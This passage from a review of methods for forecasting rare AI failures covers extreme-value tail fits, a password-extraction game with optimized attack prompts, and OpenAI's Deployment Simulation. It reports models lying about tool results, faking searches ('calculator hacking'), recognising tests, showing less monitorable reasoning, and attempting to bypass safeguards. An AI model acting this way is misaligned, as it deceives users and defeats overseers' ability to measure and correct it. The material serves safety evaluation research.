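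Schwarzer and Niekum wrote 1,870 prompts for each of 40 passwords. For each password, 1,864 prompts were moderately tricky requests, and the other six (0.32%) ended in a 24-token string that a search algorithm had optimized to make the model emit that password. They tested on half of the prompts, 935 per password, including three of the optimized ones. They randomly assigned 44 of these to the evaluation set and the other 891 to the deployment set. In about 87% of such splits, all three optimized prompts are in the deployment set, so the forecaster fits a line to tricky requests alone.

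In a version with stricter instructions to the model, the forecast for one password was about 3 in 100 billion, but the most dangerous deployment prompt had a 38% chance of extracting it. The split behind this forecast gave a larger error than 199 of 200 random splits for the same password, though the root-mean-square error over those 200 splits was still 5.3 orders of magnitude. For each of the other 34 passwords in the test, the most dangerous prompt was even more likely to succeed, and for 31 of them it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

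If a kind of task makes up a fraction ε of all tasks, the chance that m evaluation tasks contain none of it while N deployment tasks contain at least one is approximately

e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε))

For the purchasing company, m is 10,000 and N is a million on the first day. A kind of task that makes up between about one in 14,000 and one in 1.4 million of all tasks has at least a roughly even chance of being absent from the test but appearing that day. The chance peaks at about 95% at a frequency of one in 220,000. Invoices in a particular script, or payments through a particular free port, could easily fall in this range.

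Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto fit with an estimated shape parameter contains no more information than a straight line about a kind of task missing from the evaluation set, and that using more scores or changing the rank convention doesn't add any. Calibration, which adjusts new forecasts according to the errors of past ones, can remove an error that recurs in the same form. But two evaluation sets with nearly identical scores can be followed by deployment sets with very different rare prompts, and no adjustment of the forecast can distinguish the two cases.

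Schwarzer and Niekum set the frequency of the optimized prompts so that this failure would occur. The game therefore proves that a forecast can go badly wrong in this way, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are distributed like this.

### Forecasts on real users' prompts

For a more natural test, they used 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The score was the probability that a model's reply begins with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested six sizes of Qwen3 and five of Google's Gemma 3, all open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, without further training. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts, and they repeated every forecast 200 times with new random draws.

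For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest observed probability ranged from 5 times the forecast (Gemma 3 1B) to 246 times (Gemma 3 27B). Forecast accuracy did not steadily improve or worsen with model size in either family. These worst-case ratios overstate the typical error, and the evaluation set had only 44 prompts, compared with the 100 to 1,000 that Jones and colleagues used. The score also covers only the first word of a reply, so it is weak evidence about harmful content later in the reply.

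Schwarzer and Niekum show an example with 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts in which the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60. They chose this example for its large error, the ninth most negative of 40. Over 200 random splits of the same prompts, the root-mean-square error was 1.5 orders of magnitude.

On larger WildChat samples, the error was often in the opposite direction. The table gives the average error in steps for five scores, with deployment sets ten times as large as the evaluation sets. If the tail were perfectly straight, every entry would be about +0.8.

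| Score | 1,000 evaluation prompts | 5,000 evaluation prompts | 25,000 evaluation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Probability of an offensive first word | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
| Toxicity of the reply, from the Detoxify classifier | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Average improbability per token | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Total improbability of the reply | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

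Only the average improbability moved steadily towards the value for a straight tail. The forecast for offensive first words was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000, while the total improbability went from too high to too low. A back-test at one scale can therefore suggest even the wrong direction of error at the next scale up.

Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the large positive errors come from scores with an upper limit. If the limit lies between the highest evaluation scores and the scores that the deployment set would otherwise reach, the observed maximum stops near the limit while the fitted line continues past it. A missing failure mode causes the opposite error. They got a similar error from a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, but they could not confirm the explanation by varying the size of the evaluation set.

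These results led to a revision of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that gives much more weight to the forecasts that were too low on real prompts. The abstract of the first version described a "built-in bias toward over-prediction in the typical case" and called this the safety-favorable direction. That statement is still correct for the noise term, but a regulator who took it as describing the whole method would have expected most errors to be on the safe side.

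### Training a model to have a predictable tail

The missing failure mode depends on the model as well as the test, since a model that handled the rare tasks like the common ones would not fail unexpectedly on them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make the forecast work. At each training step, they randomly split all the prompts for one password into an evaluation set and a deployment set, and fit the line to the ten highest evaluation scores. They then measure the squared gaps between the extended line and the deployment scores beyond the range of the evaluation set, and adjust the model's parameters to shrink them. This is possible because the whole calculation is differentiable, so they can compute exactly how each parameter affects the forecast error.

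Without safeguards, the model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In an early demonstration without them, the forecast chance of a leak on the most dangerous prompt was 35% before training, while the true chance was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the true chance was 98.3%.

To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum block every adjustment that would reduce the forecast error by raising a prompt's risk score. They also draw a new random split at every step. With a fixed split, training raised the scores of the prompts in the evaluation set, and the error on new passwords stayed orders of magnitude higher. They penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour to try to preserve its usefulness, and hold out seven of the 40 passwords for the final test.

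On those unseen passwords, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The factor of 60 is the average of the ratios from ten runs, while the ratio of the average errors is about 44. Because these are squared errors, the typical error shrank by a factor of seven or eight.

The second experiment used the simulated agent that must cross a grid while avoiding traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were dense with them, so an evaluation set of 96 layouts usually contained no trap-dense layouts and a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three. Training with the new method reduced the squared error 14-fold and cut the worst shortfall to less than a third. But ordinary training to perform well on the same layouts reduced the error 15-fold. The new method did better only after calibration, when it reduced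 the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

Part of the gain in the password game comes from shrinking the tail instead of straightening it. When all the leak probabilities become negligible and crowd together, the gaps between forecast and observation shrink too. On a harder version of the game, Schwarzer and Niekum recalculated the error with the spread of scores restored to its original size, and the apparent 185-fold improvement became a fivefold worsening. They treat this recalculation as a diagnostic, not as the correct measure, and a deployer who mainly wants fewer leaks would not mind a shrunken tail.

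A gentler version, which keeps the spread and the scores close to their original values, reduced the squared error 4.4-fold on passwords and 3.2-fold on WildChat prompts, so the typical error roughly halved. Most of that gain remained after the adjustment for spread, and the models still answered ordinary prompts normally.

### What went wrong when training used the measure

The first training runs on WildChat prompts reduced the forecast error, but the models collapsed. All twelve runs, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, lowered the error on unseen prompts, in one case 560-fold. Afterward, the models' most likely first token was the same pair of asterisks on all 256 ordinary test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum examined full replies for three model sizes, and none of 16 ordinary prompts received a usable answer. They don't count these runs as evidence for the method.

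The penalty meant to prevent this was applied to the wrong token. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it replies, and the penalty measured change at the token that opens the reasoning. The risk score came from the first token of a reply without reasoning, which the penalty did not constrain. Training therefore changed the model at the token used for the score, while the penalty detected little change.

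The same mismatch affected a claim about the password game. In the first version, ordinary fine-tuning against leaks seemed to disturb the model more than 100 times as much as the new method did. At the token where the risk score is read, the ratio is only 1.8. The new method still did better on full replies, with its models answering 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with at most nine for ordinary fine-tuning.

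These cases show that once a model is trained against a measure, the measure may stop tracking the failure. In the password game, a leak counts only if the password is the next token, so even a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude does not show that the model would withhold the password later in its reply. If the purchasing company trained its agent until the reviewers' scores formed a predictable tail, the agent might learn to avoid whatever alarms reviewers, such as mentioning a supplier's owners, and keep paying sanctioned firms.

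In the harder password game, the forecasts also improved under four other forecasting methods not used in training. This is some evidence that the gains are not just artefacts of the fitted line. But all of these methods use the same risk scores, so the result does not rule out that the scores themselves have become misleading.

The method also needs examples of the rare failure. The training passwords came with their own optimized prompts, and the held-out passwords were tested with the same type of attack. If a kind of dangerous task is missing from the training data, it can remain as surprising as before.

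### Three false findings about tail shape

A forecast can go wrong before any extrapolation if the estimate of the tail's shape is wrong. Zhou asked whether two language models could be equally toxic on average and in their worst tenth of replies, yet differ in the shape parameter ξ. Before the main runs of 30,000 prompts per model, Zhou pre-registered the rules that any claim of such a difference would have to satisfy. Pre-registration stops a researcher from choosing the analysis after seeing which one gives a result.

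Each claim had to pass five checks, which Zhou calls gates:

| Gate | Requirement for each pair of models | False finding that it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | The 95% interval for the difference in average score lies within ±0.10 | None |
| Equal worst tenth | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20 | None |
| Sample size | At least 500 excesses per model | A difference in ξ of 0.28 |
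| Goodness of fit | The excesses are consistent with a generalized Pareto distribution | Heavy tails in a capped score |
| Threshold stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points | A difference in ξ of 0.14 at a single threshold |

To pass the gates on averages, a pair of models needed positive evidence that their averages were equal. A test that found no significant difference was not enough, because a small test can miss a large difference. A pair that passed also needed non-overlapping 95% intervals for ξ and an estimated difference of more than 0.10.

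In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, a model and a copy with noisy inputs seemed to differ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

The heavy tails came from the cap on Detoxify's scores. Of one model's replies above the 99th percentile, 14% scored above 0.9. As scores cluster near the cap, the best fit becomes a uniform distribution between the threshold and the cap, which is a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = −1. This explains why one model could appear to have a heavy tail at one threshold and an extremely short one at another.

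The logit transformation removed the heavy tails, but this kind of transformation does not guarantee a good forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum applied a similar formula to their Detoxify scores before forecasting, and their forecasts were still 1 to 2.5 steps too high.

The third false finding, the difference of 0.14 at a single threshold, would have been the easiest to publish because that pair of models met every requirement except threshold stability. The estimate for one of the two models varied by about 0.17 as the threshold changed, which was more than the apparent difference between them.

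Zhou's minimum of 1,570 excesses per model for detecting a difference of 0.10 comes from a general formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two shape parameters near zero, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs

n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

excesses, so halving Δ to 0.05 quadruples the requirement. A difference of 0.10 is far from negligible in a forecast. In the purchasing example with a violation eight units above the threshold, moving ξ from 0 to 0.1 raises the expected number of unlawful payments in a million tasks from 17 to about 140.

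Even that sample size is a minimum, because Zhou's full rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. On simulated data, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The detection rate reached 80% when the true difference was about 0.15.

None of the six pairs of models met all the requirements, but this is weak evidence that their tails have the same shape. Only one pair met both requirements on averages, and its estimated difference was 0.095, just below the limit of 0.10. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile for the final comparison after seeing the fits, because it was the only threshold at which all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test. At that threshold, 30,000 prompts leave about 300 excesses per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500, and the comparison would usually miss a true difference of 0.10.

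Zhou acknowledges that the protocol has never approved a finding on real data. It has stopped three errors, but nobody yet knows whether it would approve a genuine difference in tail shape. The scale and threshold also changed during the analysis, and Zhou concedes that an analyst who wanted a positive result could get one by making similar changes that look reasonable.

### An earlier score that overstated robustness

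Extreme value theory had already misled researchers in a neighbouring field. Schwarzer and Niekum trace its use in machine-learning safety to CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels slightly, and CLEVER estimates the smallest change that could work.

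If a classifier prefers "cat" to "dog" by a margin of 2, and no small change to the image can reduce this margin faster than 4 per unit of change, then no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can flip the label. Nobody can check how steeply the margin changes at every point near the image, so CLEVER samples random points in batches and records the steepest slope in each. It fits these maxima with the extreme value distribution that has an upper limit, and uses the fitted limit as its estimate of the steepest slope anywhere nearby.

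Ian Goodfellow showed later in 2018 that the score can be far too high. If a classifier rounds its inputs, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, so every sampled slope is zero and the score implies that no change can flip the label, even though a tiny change that crosses one of the jumps may do so. This problem, called gradient masking, was already well known because it also made weak defences look strong against attacks that follow the slope. Goodfellow's broader objection was that an estimate of a lower limit provides no guarantee, since the true value may be lower than the estimate.

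Weng and colleagues replied that year with an extension of the method. When the classifier contains a step such as rounding, the evaluator replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes, and the score again reflects the classifier's underlying sensitivity. This fixes the problem in the example if the evaluator knows which part of the system hides the slopes and can replace it. The comparable problem for an AI agent is a risk score that stays flat until the agent fails, and there may be no known component to replace.

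### Checks before trusting a fitted tail

A developer should choose the score scale, the threshold and the number of tasks before looking at the results. The number of tasks should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the purchasing company would cancel the release at 140 unlawful payments a day but not at 17, it needs enough excesses to distinguish a ξ of 0.1 from a ξ of 0. Its 500 excesses from 10,000 tasks are too few.

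Reading the highest-scoring tasks takes little effort and can catch problems that statistical tests miss. If many scores sit just below a cap, the scale needs stretching or the scorer needs replacing. If the top tasks are of a different kind from those just below them, one curve should not describe both. It is necessary to check the estimate at a range of thresholds as well as run goodness-of-fit tests, because Zhou's pilot passed those tests with an estimate that was mostly noise.

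A developer can also back-test the method on its evaluation data. It could use the scores on 100 tasks to forecast the highest score among 900 others, then use 1,000 to forecast the highest among 9,000, and repeat each test with many random splits. If the forecasts are too low at one scale and too high at the other, as with the offensive first words, an extrapolation to a million tasks has little support. Consistent results would be encouraging, but they could not reveal a kind of task missing from all 10,000.

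Known rare kinds of task therefore need their own tests. If sea freight makes up one purchase in 50,000, the company can write 500 freight tasks. Suppose the agent pays a sanctioned party in ten of them. Freight then adds 0.02 × 1/50,000 to the overall failure rate, which is 0.4 unlawful payments a day at a million tasks a day. A random test of 10,000 tasks would most likely have missed these failures. This method works only for kinds of task that someone has thought of, and it requires a separate estimate of how common each one is.

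If the model was trained on the risk score, the forecast also needs a measure that was not used in training, and someone should read complete outputs. In the collapsed Qwen3 models, replies to 16 ordinary prompts were enough to reveal a failure that the penalty had missed.

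## A forecast checked against production traffic

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often successive versions of GPT-5 would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what the released models did. This is the first back-test described here that followed new models into real use. The method, Deployment Simulation, counts failures instead of fitting a tail, so its errors do not come from extrapolating to rarer events.

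### How the simulation works

The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. It keeps only the part of each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix), and the candidate model writes the next reply. The purchasing company could do the same with last month's requests to its old agent, cutting each one off at a random point and letting the new agent take the next step.

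An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team isn't already tracking. For each kind it finds, the team writes a grader, a set of instructions that another model follows to decide whether a reply counts. They then freeze the graders and use the share of simulated replies that each one flags as the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

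The forecast and the observed rate rely on the same graders, so the graders' mistakes largely cancel out. If a grader missed half of all failures, both rates would be half the true rate, and the forecast would look perfect.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses any change a new model might cause in what users write. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

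The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, access through other software, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, such as sexual content or hate, and nine categories of misalignment, such as lying about the results of a tool.

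### Forecasting without seeing the outcome

An outcome-blinded forecast is one that forecasters fix before they see the result. A simulation involves many choices, such as which weeks of traffic to use, and someone who knows the result may unintentionally favour choices that reproduce it.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before first looking at the outcomes. The team therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but too late to inform the release decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because the team made them retrospectively.

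After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error in a rival forecast and a wrongly copied production rate. Both corrections made the team's own method look worse.

### Results for GPT-5.4

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
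| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was about 21 times too low and also wrong about the direction of change.

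Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. Of the 20, twelve were too low and seven were too high, so the errors more often made the model look safer than it was.

The forecasts and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. The categories differ in frequency by a factor of 100 or more, so any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that rates are unchanged from GPT-5.2. That assumption is off by a median factor of about 1.5 and by a factor of five at worst.

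The team's formal test gave the same answer. They scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the observed count of K failures in N replies:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test did not support the claim that simulating beats assuming no change. Three common behaviours (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) affected the average about four times as much as the other 17 categories combined. A forecast for extremism that was 3.5 times too low barely affected the average.

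The simulation did better against a forecast based on Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The researchers converted results on these prompts into production rates with a line fitted to the three earlier models. This was possible in nine categories, and the simulation was more accurate in six of them, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected the rival forecast after seeing the outcomes.

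### The direction of change

A developer may care most about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Over the three releases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts had drawn no unsafe reply from any model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

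The cut-off of 1.5 applies to the change that actually happened, which nobody knows before release. It also affects the comparison with the previous model's rate, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category that meets the cut-off. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine that changed less.

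The published rates for disallowed content allow a rough check of how far a developer can trust a large predicted change before release. They include about a dozen predicted changes of at least 1.5-fold, and the direction was right in about ten. Both misses were for GPT-5.2, where the simulation predicted that violent wrongdoing and graphic violence would fall. Violent wrongdoing rose, and graphic violence stayed level.

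### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by more than chance explains. It was based on about 200,000 conversations. At the rate later observed, that sample would have contained about 70 cases, but the forecast rate corresponds to about three.

To separate the possible causes of the forecast's error, the team reran the simulation after release, with GPT-5.4 continuing conversations from its own users. The rerun differs from the original forecast because the conversations changed, and it differs from the real rate because the simulated environment works differently from the live product. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the rerun gives 12, and the real rate is 36. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 3, which multiply to the full error of 3.6. If one factor is above 1 and the other is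 below 1, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Without the environmental error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that served real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

OpenAI calls this good news because an engineering fault is easier to fix than a change in what users ask. It is also some evidence for the premise that deployment tasks resemble the tested ones. But the decomposition covers only one release, and GPT-5.4 did much the same things for users as GPT-5.2. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence about a model with substantially new abilities.

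The rerun also needs conversations with the released model, so it can diagnose an error only after release. Before release, a developer could run the old model on its own users' conversations and compare the result with the old model's real rate. This would reveal faults in the environment that affect both models, but not faults that affect only the new one.

Rates also drift while the same model stays in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI had adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the researchers suggest sampling only the most recent traffic. OpenAI used the same kind of forecast in the system card for GPT-5.5 and warned that shifts in traffic and in its own processing make the estimates imperfect.

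### Whether models notice the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The team measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how overseers will judge the model.

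| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

All three figures are slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because the basic simulation has fewer tool errors and unexpected file changes, which can make a model suspect a test even in real use.

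These figures are already dated. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The publication Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's main contributors, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability. It also reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a later system card in which OpenAI reports another increase. The decline in monitorability matters for the forecasts because the graders for misalignment read the model's reasoning. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning than its predecessor did, its measured failure rate could fall while its behaviour stays the same.

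OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that Deployment Simulation has the same problem as other tests. Even when a task comes from real use, an inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can reveal that the setting is artificial.

The same post describes a second comparison, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable situations from real Codex use. The models did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the Argentine outlet Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test therefore overstated the failure rate, although people usually worry that models behave better when they know they are being watched.

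The explanation may be how the models interpreted the test. Their outputs mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. Models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test could be used to rank models even though its rates were wrong. Hsu and Arnesen compared models in a fixed test and did not forecast a release, so Deployment Simulation remains the main published back-test of pre-release failure rates.

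### Agents that use tools

Regenerating a chat reply requires little besides the conversation, but an agent may call hundreds of tools, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems could also do harm.

The team has a second language model simulate the tool results. To make the results realistic, they give it a record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools.

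They then showed another model, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. This judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool model had no aids and 49.5% when the tool model had all four. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. A more capable agent might still notice what GPT-5.4 missed.

Rates of misalignment in simulated GPT-5.4 runs were roughly within the margin of error of those in real GPT-5.4 runs. This comparison tests the simulated environment, since both sets of runs used the same model. The paper also gives forecasts for the newer GPT-5.5 but does not compare them with GPT-5.5's behavior in real use, so forecasting from one model to the next has no published back-test for agents.

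OpenAI has kept using the method. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the market research firm Futurum Group, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 simulated Codex tasks. It never tried to get around a safeguard that Sol had tried to get around 5% of the time. Even if all 54,000 tasks gave Astra an opportunity to do so, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one attempt in 18,000 tasks.

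### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can repeat the main back-test, because it requires private conversations. To see what outsiders could do, the team ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Its predictions differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 63.9% of the time.

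Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories and found a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. WildChat, a public chat dataset, dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely related to tool use, where the raw errors were about 37 times as large as elsewhere. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader only raised the average error on misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

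Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found anything misaligned in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that appear in both, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built to provoke serious misalignment in invented scenarios (rank correlation 0.97). Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs rare, serious failures. A more cautious explanation is that common faults such as invented facts also drive much of Petri's score, in which case the agreement provides little information about rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll do not choose between the two explanations.

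### How rare a failure the method can reach

The team also registered a hypothesis that no previously unlisted kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of 0.00286% or more, about one reply in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 sampled replies, and that at most ten unlisted kinds existed. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A behaviour expected to appear 20 times just meets this condition, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286%.

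The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The assumption that it would find one rests mainly on calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later showed that auditing simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have caught it before release. But calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so this result is weak evidence that the audit can spot a rare one.

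Before release, the team had fewer conversations to work with, and OpenAI puts the limit of the method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a purchasing agent handling a million tasks a day would still make five unlawful payments daily. Estimates near the limit are also rough. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism corresponds to only about two simulated cases.

Sampling ten times as many conversations lowers the smallest detectable failure rate only tenfold, so the researchers suggest biased sampling for rarer failures. Jones and colleagues' method of forecasting from the tail could also be applied to simulated replies.

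Either addition would inherit the errors found here. Calculator hacking was about 21 times too rare in the simulated environment, and extending a tail fitted to simulated replies would not correct this. But traffic from before and after a release would allow a test that Jones and colleagues could not run. A developer could fit a tail to 10,000 old conversations and check its forecast against the most dangerous of a million new ones.

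Old conversations also contain few requests for things the old model could not do. If the company's new agent can sign contracts and the old one could not, last month's requests will contain almost no contracts to sign. Because this failure mode is missing from the data, neither a larger nor a biased sample of those requests would show how the new agent handles a contract with a sanctioned party.

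## Near-miss ratios and accident precursors in industry

Safety engineers were forecasting rare disasters from common mishaps long before language models existed. Insurers and factory managers counted minor accidents and multiplied by a fixed ratio. Nuclear regulators estimated the chance that each mishap would have ended in a meltdown. Both methods can be checked against decades of accident records, which are not yet available for AI systems.

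### Heinrich's and Bird's ratios

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property, and 600 with no visible injury or damage. The 600 came from interviews, since companies seldom report accidents that cause no harm.

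Many users treated the ratios as a forecasting tool, expecting about ten major injuries at a plant with 3,000 harmless accidents. They also inferred that accidents of every severity have the same causes, and therefore that halving the harmless ones would halve the major ones. Heinrich encouraged this second inference by writing that the main causes of accidents without injury are, in the average case, identical to those of major injuries. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls this a myth and urges safety professionals to stop repeating it.

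A ratio of this kind is an average, but some of Heinrich's advice treats it as the number of accidents that will happen before a serious injury. In his first edition, he tells supervisors that a careless act occurs about 300 times before a serious injury results, so they have plenty of time to step in. But if each accident has a one-in-330 chance of causing a major injury, there is a 26% chance of at least one major injury in the first 100 accidents.

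Users have also misread the major injury category at the top of the triangle. Heinrich defined a major injury as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and he noted that most of these were not deaths, fractures or lost limbs. Manuele describes a safety director who thought his company had confirmed the ratio because it had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work, although all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

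### Lost data and different causes

Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers. Manuele asked Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, whether he had found the original research, and Petersen said he had worked only from the earlier editions. The first three editions mention "a most interesting and absorbing study", and the fourth, published 28 years after the first, gives the number of cases in it as more than 5,000. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, put the number at about 50,000.

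The description of the 330 accidents also changed, from having the same cause in the first edition, to being of the same kind in the second, to being of the same kind and involving the same person in the third. Heinrich reported no new data to explain these revisions. Manuele calculates that 5,000 cases in these proportions would include more than 4,500 accidents without injury, which companies at the time would rarely have recorded. He also applies the ratio to a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor, and it gives the worker a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

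The objection about causes matters more for forecasting, because better data could in principle produce a sound ratio. Manuele cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance, an American body that collects injury claims. Claim frequency fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008, but from 1999 to 2003 claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. According to a bulletin from DNV, a risk-management company, when companies manage small incidents well, the rate of small incidents falls but the rate of major accidents stays the same or even rises slightly.

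The insurance figures show that the decline wasn't proportional, but they don't show that the causes are unrelated, since expensive claims fell too. Studies that examined causes directly reached different conclusions. According to Yorio and Moore, Wright and van der Schaaf found that severe and minor events on British railways had consistent causes, while Saloniemi and Oksanen found distinct causes for the two kinds of event.

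### A test on 27,000 mines

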